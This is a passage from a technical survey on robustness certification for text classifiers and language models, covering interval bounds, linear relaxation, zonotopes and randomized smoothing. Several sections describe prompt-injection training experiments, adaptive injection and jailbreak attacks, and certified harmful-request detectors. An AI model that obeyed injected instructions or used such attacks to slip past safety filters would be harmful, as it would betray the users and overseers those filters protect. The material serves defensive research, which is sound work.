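Their solution also shows that training with a large radius makes the model less accurate. In one dimension, with W = 1, inputs of variance 1 and many examples, the trained model predicts w · x/(1 + ε²) instead of w · x. At ε = 1 it predicts half the correct value, and as ε grows its prediction approaches zero. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly stable because it ignores its input.

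The theory leaves out the main difficulty with text, because its inputs, unlike tokens, can move by any small amount.

Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 in their experiments on six chat models, so those experiments don't test its predicted effect either. Embedding training made a token search less successful against all six models, but sometimes made them much less useful. For Mistral 7B, the search's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred Mistral's answers to a reference model's also fell, from 91.0% to 15.8%. Xhonneux and colleagues varied ε on Gemma and found that larger values made the model more robust but less useful.

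The bound suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. With the penalty, Vicuna 7B's preference score after adversarial training rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, and its robustness fell slightly. But Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the improvement. Strengthening the penalty had no consistent effect.

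### A case where fixed text did better

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that a model is processing for somebody else. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tested whether embedding perturbations could help Llama 3.1 8B ignore such instructions. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injected instruction and optimised them to make the model obey, then trained the model to continue its original task. They tried three positions for the embeddings, with five or ten optimisation steps.

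None of the six configurations of embedding training protected against injections better than training on fixed text with no optimisation. Injections succeeded in 98.1% of test cases against the original model, 2.2% to 7.0% after embedding training, and 1.8% after training on fixed text. Ten steps protected better than five at every position but harmed other abilities more. In the worst case, accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text.

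These tests used fixed attack templates, similar to those in the text training. When attackers adapted their wording to the model, the model trained on fixed text failed in 85% to 95% of cases. The comparison did not test the six embedding configurations against adaptive attacks, so it doesn't show which kind of training resists such attacks better. It also adjusted extra embedding vectors, whereas the earlier experiments made small changes to the embeddings of existing tokens.

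Chen and colleagues later searched over text by having a language model write and refine 240 candidate injections for each training example, and they combined this search with a new training loss. After this training, three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded in only 7% to 12% of cases. Running the searches in parallel kept the training time to 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. Researchers first turned to embedding space because searching over text took so much computation, but this no longer rules out training on text, at least for a model of this size.

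## What can be proved by computing bounds through the network?

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but a stronger attack might still succeed. A certificate proves that no attack can succeed within a stated set of changes to a text. One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate, layer by layer, limits on every value the network can produce when the text is changed in these ways. If the limits guarantee that the correct label's logit stays the highest, none of these changes can alter the prediction. The limits only have to hold near one text, so they can be much tighter than those derived from a global Lipschitz constant.

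### Synonyms in a box

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit. It starts with the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of a word and its allowed replacements. Suppose "good" has the embedding (2, −1), as before, and its replacements are "fine" at (1, −1) and "great" at (2, 0). The box then covers 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0. A linear layer and a ReLU compute

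h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

In the box, x₁ − x₂ is smallest at (1, 0) and largest at (2, −1), so it lies between 1 and 3. Similarly, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to these limits, which puts h₁ between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 1. If the logit of "positive" is h₁ + 0.5 and that of "negative" is h₂, then "positive" scores at least 1.5 and "negative" at most 1, so the label stays "positive" for all three words.

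A proof can fail even when no attack exists. Suppose the logit of "positive" is h₁ − 0.25 instead. Its lower limit is 0.75, which is below the upper limit of 1 for "negative", so the proof fails. Yet "positive" still wins by 2.75 for "good", 1.75 for "fine" and 0.75 for "great". The proof fails because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs only at (1, 0), with the highest h₂, which occurs only at (2, 0). No single input produces both, and no word is at (1, 0).

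In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used this method on small classifiers that predate most current language models. Each word had up to eight possible replacements, its nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. At test time, a language model also removed replacements that didn't fit the context. Every word could change at once, so a typical film review had about 10³¹ variants.

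The intervals for an ordinary network are too wide to prove much, so Jia and colleagues trained their models to reduce the worst loss the intervals allowed. They enlarged the boxes gradually during training. The table shows results for a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through a sliding window. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews the model classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed substitution changes the label. The attack is a genetic search.

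| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns, because the attack can miss harmful substitutions and the proof can fail on safe ones. The gap is less than one percentage point for the last model, which had an accuracy of 81% on unaltered reviews, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best model had a certified accuracy of 72.7%.

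Giving all synonyms the same embedding would ensure that substituting one for another never changes the model's output, but it can also merge words with opposite meanings, because synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and those neighbours with theirs, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

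### When only a few symbols may change

A box around every word allows all the words to change at once, which is far more than an attacker limited to three typos could change. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a smaller region. They took every text with one typo, tripled its displacement from the original, and formed the convex hull of the results and the original text.

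This region contains every text with three typos. If the typos shift the embeddings x by v₁, v₂ and v₃, the altered text x + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is the average of three corners of the region, x + 3v₁, x + 3v₂ and x + 3v₃. The number of corners therefore grows with the number of single typos, not with the number of texts that combine them.

They could also check their proofs by trying every altered version of a sentence, up to 1.4 million for one sentence. A character-level classifier trained against an attack classified 74.9% of short film reviews correctly under that attack, but only 25.8% when they tried all combinations of up to three typos. The attack had missed, for example, that typing "sern" for "seen" changed the label of "you've seen them a million times". The classifier trained on interval bounds scored 73.1% in both tests, but this training reduced its accuracy on unaltered text from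 79.8% to 74.2%. Synonyms allow far fewer combinations than typos, and with them the two kinds of training differed by only about two points in the exhaustive test.

All these networks had few layers. Each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide and widens them further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

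### Why attention is harder to bound

A linear layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the altered text. Interval arithmetic bounds a product by the smallest and largest of the four products of the factors' limits, which ignores any connection between the factors. For example, if both factors are the same number x between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −1.

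Softmax adds a similar problem. Suppose three positions have attention scores between −1 and 1. One position's weight is highest (0.79) when its score is 1 and the others are −1, and lowest (0.06) when these are reversed. Each limit is correct, but the three upper limits sum to 2.36, while real weights always sum to 1. If all three positions pass on the value 10, their weighted average is exactly 10, yet the intervals only bound it between 1.9 and 23.6. The next layer multiplies these intervals together again.

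### Linear relaxation

We can avoid much of this waste by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the example with "good", the input to the second ReLU, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, lies between −1 and 1. In that range ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. In the case where the intervals failed, the margin of "positive" over "negative" is then at least

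x₁ − x₂ − 0.25 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.25

The smallest value of this expression in the box is 0.25, at (1, 0), so the proof now succeeds. The proof works because x₁ and x₂ remain in the formula and partly cancel.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended this method to attention. To bound a product xy where x ≥ l and y ≥ m, they used the fact that (x − l)(y − m) cannot be negative, which gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ mx + ly − lm. A similar step gives an upper bound. If both factors lie between 0 and 1, the bounds are 0 ≤ xy ≤ x. They split softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, with linear bounds for each nonlinear step.

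They trained transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 coordinates to classify sentiment. They then let the embedding of one word move in any direction and searched for the largest certified radius. The table gives average Euclidean radii on ten business reviews from Yelp. For comparison, the last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the label.

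| Layers | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Linear relaxation certifies a radius more than 1,500 times as large as intervals do with one layer, and 100 million times as large with three. But the radius still shrinks with depth, from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. It fell less on film reviews, from 69% to 29%. When two words could move at once, the radius for three layers on Yelp was only 0.035, even on shorter reviews.

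The calculation took 24 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor for models with a quarter of the usual vector size. Tracing every bound back through attention to the input took 140 to 181 seconds and gave almost the same radii. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it too hard to bound tightly.

They also used the radii as attributions, since the model may be sensitive to a word with a small radius. They compared the rankings with human ratings of how strongly each word expresses sentiment, from 0 for neutral to 2. The words ranked least important had an average rating of 0.01 when ranked by radius and 0.40 when ranked by gradient norm. For the words ranked most important, the averages were 0.57 by radius and 0.47 by gradient norm. The radii therefore agree better with people's ratings, but this is weaker evidence about what the model relies on.

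### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to keep track of how quantities depend on each other. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define it as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number ε between −1 and 1. The box around "good" becomes

x₁ = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = −0.5 + 0.5ε₂

The first hidden value is then h₁ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. The second ReLU is not linear over its input range, so we approximate it linearly and add a new symbol ε₃ for the error, which gives h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃. In the case where the intervals failed, the margin is 1.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.75ε₂ − 0.25ε₃. Its minimum is 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, the same as with linear relaxation.

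Zonotopes represent sums exactly but can only approximate products, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) explains. Multiplying two zonotope expressions produces terms like ε₁ε₂, and replacing each term with a new symbol discards its dependence on ε₁ and ε₂. The symbols also accumulate from layer to layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes removing some of them to keep the calculation fast.

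Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues adapted zonotopes to transformers in 2021. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes two techniques from that work, one that reduces the number of symbols and one that enforces the rule that attention weights sum to 1. In the example where three positions all pass on the value 10, this rule alone would fix the average at exactly 10.

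Liao and colleagues instead computed the exact distance to the nearest input that changes the label. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, and gave the resulting equations to an optimisation program. They tested the method on small transformers that predict when a car will leave its lane, a task that involves no text. The transformers tended to be less robust than simpler networks of similar size.

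### Choosing between two bounds

If x and y are both between 0 and 1, each is an upper bound on their product xy. When x = 1 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.1, so y is the exact bound and x is ten times too large. The smaller of the two is at least as tight as either one, but it isn't linear, and keeping both bounds for every product would require exponentially many combinations.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a mixture instead. In the example, the bound is (1 − α)x + αy, which is valid for every α between 0 and 1. One version of their method sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. The other adjusts every α by gradient descent to raise the lower limit on the margin.

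They tested transformers with up to six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 coordinates. They also tested TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers and vectors of 312 coordinates. As in the earlier work, they let one word's embedding move, but they measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The table gives the average time in seconds to find the certified radius for one word of a film review.

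| Model | Shi and colleagues' bounds | Rule | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

The gains were largest with six layers, where the optimised bounds enlarged the certified radius by up to 3.6 times and the rule enlarged it by up to 1.8 times. With one layer there was little difference. In a separate test on a three-layer model with a fixed radius, optimisation raised the lower limit on the margin by only 0.5% on average. Better bounds for softmax raised it by 1.2%, and the two together raised it by 1.6%.

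Computing bounds for the six-layer model takes about 16 minutes per word, so covering each word of a 30-word sentence separately would take about eight hours. The resulting certificates would not cover changes to two words at once.

### A ball of vectors or a list of words

A certificate for a small embedding ball, unlike one for a set of synonyms, may cover no text except the original. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the practical use of their certificates for text.

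Better bounds alone would not solve this. In the Yelp experiment, the nearest word that changed a one-layer model's label was about 1.0 away on average. A correct certificate's ball has to exclude that word, so it would also leave out a harmless synonym at a distance of 1.2.

A box around the embeddings of the chosen synonyms includes every text that can be made by substituting them, however far apart the embeddings are. But a guarantee over this box is less useful if the list omits a synonym or includes a replacement that changes the meaning.

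Linear bounds can make better use of the list. In the example with "good", the lower bound on the margin was 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.25. We can minimise it over just the three words instead of the whole box, which raises the guaranteed margin from 0.25 to 0.75. When several words may change, the bound is a sum with one term for each position, so we can cover every combination by choosing the worst word at each position separately, without listing the combinations.

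### Certificates that allow insertions and deletions

Like balls, boxes can't cover insertions and deletions. They also fail if any character may replace any other, because the box at each position then contains the whole alphabet, and the boxes together contain every text of that length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method that avoids boxes by building a character-level convolutional classifier whose margin changes by at most 1 per edit.

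To calculate a Lipschitz constant for each layer, LipsLev needs a distance between sequences of vectors that may differ in length. It uses a version of edit distance in which replacing vector a with b costs ‖a − b‖ and inserting or deleting a costs ‖a‖. The constant then has three factors:

- One character edit changes the sequence of embeddings by at most M, which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
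- The convolution applies matrices K₁ to K_q to q neighbouring vectors. Each input vector affects q outputs, so the layer multiplies a change by at most ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖. The ReLU that follows cannot enlarge it.
- The classifier adds up the vectors at all positions and takes the dot product with a weight vector for each label. This multiplies the change in the margin between labels a and b by at most ‖w_a − w_b‖.

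The product of these factors bounds the change in the margin per edit. LipsLev divides each layer's output by its own factor during training, so each edit changes the margin by at most 1. If the correct label leads by 2.3, no two edits can change the prediction. Computing the certificate takes only one pass through the network.

The main experiments used one convolutional layer. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the classifier got 74.80% of the unaltered texts right. Its verified accuracy was 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Testing every possible single edit gave a true accuracy of 62.07% at distance 1, so LipsLev proved robustness for about five in eight of the robust texts. At distance 2, where exhaustive testing took too long, the classifier still got 46.47% of the texts right under an attack.

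LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per text, while trying all single edits took 29 seconds. An adapted interval method took 32 seconds and verified 29.10% of texts, so it was slower than trying every edit and gave a weaker result. But at distance 1, the interval method's best results were higher than LipsLev's on two sets of film reviews, with 33.9% against 18.7% on one and 61.5% against 31.4% on the other.

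The limit on the margin lowers accuracy a lot. On validation data from the first of those sets, classifiers trained in the ordinary way reached 86% to 89% accuracy, depending on the norm, but LipsLev could verify none of their predictions. LipsLev's own classifiers reached 63% to 67%, while always giving the same label would have scored about 56%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers. Editing one character can change many tokens, as in the earlier "revolutipn" example. Transformers that avoid this by reading single characters tend to classify poorly. Standard attention also has no global Lipschitz constant.

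### The largest models so far

The largest transformers in these experiments are the six-layer model and TinyBERT. Both classify sentiment and are much smaller than current language models, which have billions of parameters and generate text. Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful bounds for models that produce sequences, such as translations. A proof for a generated answer would have to cover every token the model chooses, and each choice becomes part of the next input.

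Even for small transformers, Shi and colleagues had to simplify normalization. They removed the division by the standard deviation because this made the bounds tighter, and Liu and colleagues did the same. Accuracy barely fell in these small models, but a certificate for the simplified network doesn't apply to a standard one. Certifying an existing language model this way would require bounds for its original normalization layers, whose outputs can change very sharply with small changes in input.

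## What can be proved by averaging over random changes to the text?

Bounds computed layer by layer become too loose to be useful for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using only the model's outputs. It runs the model on many randomly changed copies of an input and returns the most common label. The robustness certificate applies to this combined prediction, not to the underlying model, which can have any size or design.

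### Gaussian noise on images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for images. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

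R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −1.28 and R = 0.64.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. In the worst case, the base classifier's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the change. With p_A = 0.9, this surface lies 1.28σ from the original image, so moving the cloud that far puts half of it on the wrong side. This worst-case classifier fits the observed probabilities, so those probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A later version of the result uses the Lipschitz constant and shows that Φ⁻¹ of each label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however steep the base classifier is.

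More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, its accuracy fell to 44%, but it could certify a radius of 3 for 12% of images.

### Gaussian noise on embeddings

The same theorem holds if we add the noise to token embeddings, but R is then a distance in embedding space. To cover even one token swap, R must be at least the distance to the nearest other token, typically 1.0 to 1.2 times the embedding's length. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, R is only about 4σ, so σ must be at least 0.25 times the embedding's length. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise is then at least 16 times as long as the embedding. In the experiment on Nemotron described earlier, noise 14.2 times as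 long hid a token's identity in half of the cases. The classifier would therefore have to work on texts in which most tokens are unrecognisable on their own.

In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to a model's hidden layers and mask the tokens with the largest gradients. This raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews under the TextFooler attack from 5.9% to 56.4%. That is good evidence of resistance to TextFooler, but the radius in their theorem is a distance between vectors and doesn't certify robustness to any number of word changes.

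### Masking most of the text

A certificate that counts edits needs noise that acts on tokens. Suppose a text has n tokens, and each random copy keeps k of them and masks the rest. An attacker replaces d tokens. If a copy keeps none of the replaced tokens, it looks exactly the same as the corresponding copy of the original text, so its vote cannot change. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k tokens from n, the probability that the attacker affects a copy is

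Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

For n = 50, k = 5 and d = 2, Δ = 1 − (45 · 44)/(50 · 49) = 0.192. With two labels, the vote is safe if the top label has a probability above 0.5 + 0.192 = 0.692. With more labels, the top label's lead over the runner-up must exceed 2Δ, because it may lose Δ while the runner-up gains Δ.

For a single replaced token, Δ is k/n. A majority vote can therefore certify one replacement only if the copies hide more than half of the text. In the example with 50 tokens, the top label needs a probability of 0.923 to certify five replacements and 0.987 to certify six. For seven, Δ exceeds 0.5, so even a unanimous vote is not enough.

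RanMASK, a text classifier from 2021, uses this method, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank documents.

### Random synonyms

Masks also remove words that an attacker would leave unchanged. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead replaces each word with a random one from a set of related words. Its certificate covers an attacker who may replace every word in the text, but only with synonyms from a fixed list.

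The guarantee depends on how much the replacement sets of two synonyms overlap. Suppose "good" and "fine" each have a set of 100 words and share 90 of them. Replacing "good" with "fine" changes the probability of any label by at most 0.1. Overlaps multiply when the attacker replaces several words. If the attacker replaces 20 words and the overlap is 99% for each, the probability can change by at most 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. With 90% overlap, the limit is 0.88, which is too large to certify anything.

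Ye and colleagues therefore build the sets from chains of synonyms. If a word's chains lead to at most 100 words, all of those words share one set, so the overlap is complete. Larger groups could mix words with opposite meanings, as in the group of 19,122 words described earlier, so the method keeps only the 100 closest words. The table shows how varying this limit affected a convolutional classifier of film reviews.

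| Largest set size | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets overlap too little, while large ones obscure the text's meaning. The best certified accuracy is only slightly above the 79.7% that interval training reached with the same synonyms. On Amazon reviews, smoothing certified 24.9% and interval training 14.0%. Smoothing's larger advantage is that it also works with BERT, which reached 87.4% certified accuracy on film reviews. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of the unaltered reviews correctly but only 20.1% under attack.

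### Insertions, deletions and reordering

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, use a different kind of noise for each of four operations:

- For synonym substitution, the noise favours close synonyms over distant ones.
- For reordering, it shuffles word positions uniformly.
- For insertion, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings.
- For deletion, it sets randomly chosen embeddings to zero.

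They tested LSTM and BERT classifiers on news items, Amazon reviews and film reviews, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. Each certificate has its own measure of distance, partly in embedding space, so this average does not correspond to a fixed number of edits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (*CERT-ED*, 2024) calculate that the certificates guarantee an edit distance of zero for any text longer than two words.

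CERT-ED covers insertions, deletions and substitutions with a single kind of noise, which deletes each word with probability p. To see why deletion is enough, suppose an attacker inserts "not" into "The film was good." Whenever the noise deletes "not", the rest of the copy has the same distribution as a copy of the original text. For d substitutions, all the changed words disappear with probability pᵈ. The certified edit distance is the largest whole number d for which

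pᵈ ≥ 1 − (lead of the top label)/2

If p = 0.9 and the top two labels have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the right side is 0.55, which allows five edits of any kind, compared with six if the vote is unanimous.

Huang and colleagues compared deletion with RanMASK, using the language model RoBERTa and removing 80% to 95% of the words. In the table, the median distance for masking counts only substitutions, while the median distance for deletion counts all three kinds of edit.

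| Dataset | Words per text | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy, masking | Median distance, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median distance, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 2 | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 7 | 92.1% | 8 |

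On spam and LUN, the method deleted 90% of the words, and the median certified distance of 6 is the largest that can be certified at that rate. Certifying a larger distance would require deleting more words. The deletion method was also about three times as fast as masking because its copies of the text were shorter.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof because an insertion changes the length, and therefore the rate, so copies of the original and altered texts come from different noise distributions. At the median, the certified region contains up to 10³⁰ times as many texts. In the CERT-ED experiments, however, each additional edit multiplied the number of covered texts by roughly 10⁶ to 10⁷, so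 a factor of 10³⁰ corresponds to only four or five more edits.

### How many copies it takes

There are too many possible copies to run the model on all of them, so the label probabilities have to be estimated from a random sample, and the certificate uses a lower confidence bound for p_A. If all N sampled copies get the same label, the bound is α^(1/N), where α is the accepted probability of error. With α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.993 for 1,000. In the masking example with 50 tokens, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 unanimous copies raises the number of certified replacements from five to six.

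Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. CERT-ED used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to certify it with 95% confidence. This confidence applies to each text separately, so up to 50 of 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

Using a smoothed classifier takes more computation than using the original, even without a certificate. Cohen and colleagues used only 100 copies for an ordinary prediction on ImageNet, which took 0.15 seconds. But with so few copies, the method gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

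### Can a denoiser recover the accuracy?

The theorems assume nothing about the base classifier, so it can include a second model that repairs each noisy copy before classification. The guarantee still holds as long as each copy is repaired separately. Most of the methods above train the classifier on noisy inputs, which serves the same purpose.

A denoiser can't restore information that the noise has removed. Suppose the label depends on two words and each is masked independently with probability 0.9. Both are missing from 81% of copies, and no denoiser can do better than guess what they were. Heavy noise therefore suits texts that contain many clues to their label, such as long news articles.

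Filling in the masks doesn't always help, even below this limit. *MaskPure* (2024) fills them in when classifying news by topic, and with 60% of the words masked its accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 95.7% for RanMASK. The paper also reports a median certified distance of one edit with only 10% of the words masked. The masking bound doesn't support this figure, because a changed word would appear in 90% of the copies and could reverse the votes from all of those copies.

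### Certifying a detector of harmful requests

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can be applied to a language model that is accessible only through an API. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies the robustness of detectors made by prompting a chat model to judge whether a request is harmful. The aim is to prove that an attacker cannot make a harmful request pass as harmless by substituting a few tokens.

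The detector flags a request if the probability that a noisy copy is judged harmful is at least 0.000046, rather than requiring a majority vote. Because this threshold is so low, light noise is enough. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability 0.1, and the model flags essentially every noisy copy of the original request. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all of them are masked in a fraction 0.1ᵈ of the copies, and the model still flags those copies. This fraction is above the threshold for d = 4 (0.0001) but below it for d = 5 (0.00001). More generally, if the model flags a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of the original request, it flags at least a fraction p_A − (1 − 0.1ᵈ) after the attack.

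For three replacements, p_A has to be at least 0.99905, and proving a value that high takes a very large sample. Chen and colleagues used a million copies for each of 50 harmful requests. For GPT-4o, the average certified distance was 2.00 tokens with masks and 2.02 with random tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.82 and 1.54, respectively. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average distance to zero in the configurations they checked.

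With a low threshold, the detector could also flag harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but did not measure the false alarm rate on independent data. Running the detector also takes a lot of computation. For a request right at the threshold, the model must check about 22,000 copies on average before it flags one.

The certified distances are close to what we could reasonably expect for these short requests. If a request is harmful only because it combines an action with a target, replacing those two tokens makes it harmless, so no certificate should cover two replacements. Chen and colleagues estimate from their own annotations that the harmful meaning survives any 2.12 replacements on average. When they repeated each request five times, this estimate rose to 14.6, but the best average certificate reached only 6.84. The certificates do not cover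 insertions or deletions.

Some requests are harmful only because of how a text and an image combine. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety filters for such pairs against a limited number of token changes combined with a small image change. The paper shows that separate certificates for text and image can't simply be combined, because an attacker may stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. Its method also uses a low threshold.

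### Certificates that need further assumptions

*SmoothLLM* (2023) protects a chatbot by randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once at least k of its characters change. If each of ten copies has a 70% chance of having that many characters changed, there is a 95% chance that the attack fails on at least half of them.

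This assumption may hold for a fragile string of optimised characters, but an attack written in ordinary language can survive several typos. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack still succeeds with some small probability ε after k changes. It uses tests of known attacks on models with 7 billion parameters to estimate how quickly success declines as k increases. The resulting guarantee is more realistic for those attacks, but doesn't cover every possible attack.

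*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with synonyms and applies the result to tasks including mathematical word problems and blocking harmful requests. It multiplies Δ by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that represents how reliably the synonyms restore the meaning. A smaller γ gives a larger certified distance, so the certificate is only as reliable as the value of γ.

Two other steps weaken the guarantee. First, a language model shortens the text to its most important words, and the certificate counts edits to this shortened version. One edit to the full text could change several words of the shortened version by changing which words the model keeps. Second, the method groups the random copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. Suppose 700 of 1,000 copies support a label, including 590 of the 600 in the largest group. The calculation then uses 98% instead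 of 70%. The masking bound limits how far the 70% can fall when the text is altered, but the altered text may produce a different largest group, so the same limit need not apply to the 98%.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) certify whether a model refuses or complies with a request. They keep the system prompt intact and hide random tokens of the user's message by blocking attention to them, which preserves the positions of the rest. They also fine-tune the model to judge these incomplete messages. For Llama 3, this defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% when the noise changed characters instead.

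Those experimental results are useful, but the stated condition for the certificate is too weak. Let P₀ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. Cheng and colleagues require the top label's lead to exceed 1 − 2P₀, but under the masking argument it must exceed 2(1 − P₀). If P₀ = 0.5 and the vote is 60% to 40%, the 20-point lead meets their condition. But copies that contain changed tokens may supply 50 of the top label's 60 percentage points, and if all of those votes flip, it keeps only 10%. A valid certificate at P₀ = 0.5 would need a lead above 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so nothing can be certified.

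### What a guarantee for a generated answer could mean

Good answers to the same question are rarely worded the same way, so a majority vote among whole answers usually has no winner. Chen and colleagues suggest certifying a property of the answer instead. A judge marks the answer to each noisy prompt as safe or unsafe, and the certificate bounds the probability of a safe answer after an attack. The judge could also check other properties, such as whether a calculation is correct, but the guarantee would apply only to the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong.

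Certification is much harder here than for the detector because the required probability is high. If the noise masks each token with probability β, a replaced token stays visible in a fraction 1 − β of the copies, and all of those copies might produce unsafe answers. The guaranteed probability of a safe answer is therefore at most β. To guarantee a 99% probability of a safe answer after one replacement, the noise would have to mask at least 99% of the tokens, and the model would see almost none of the text it has to answer.

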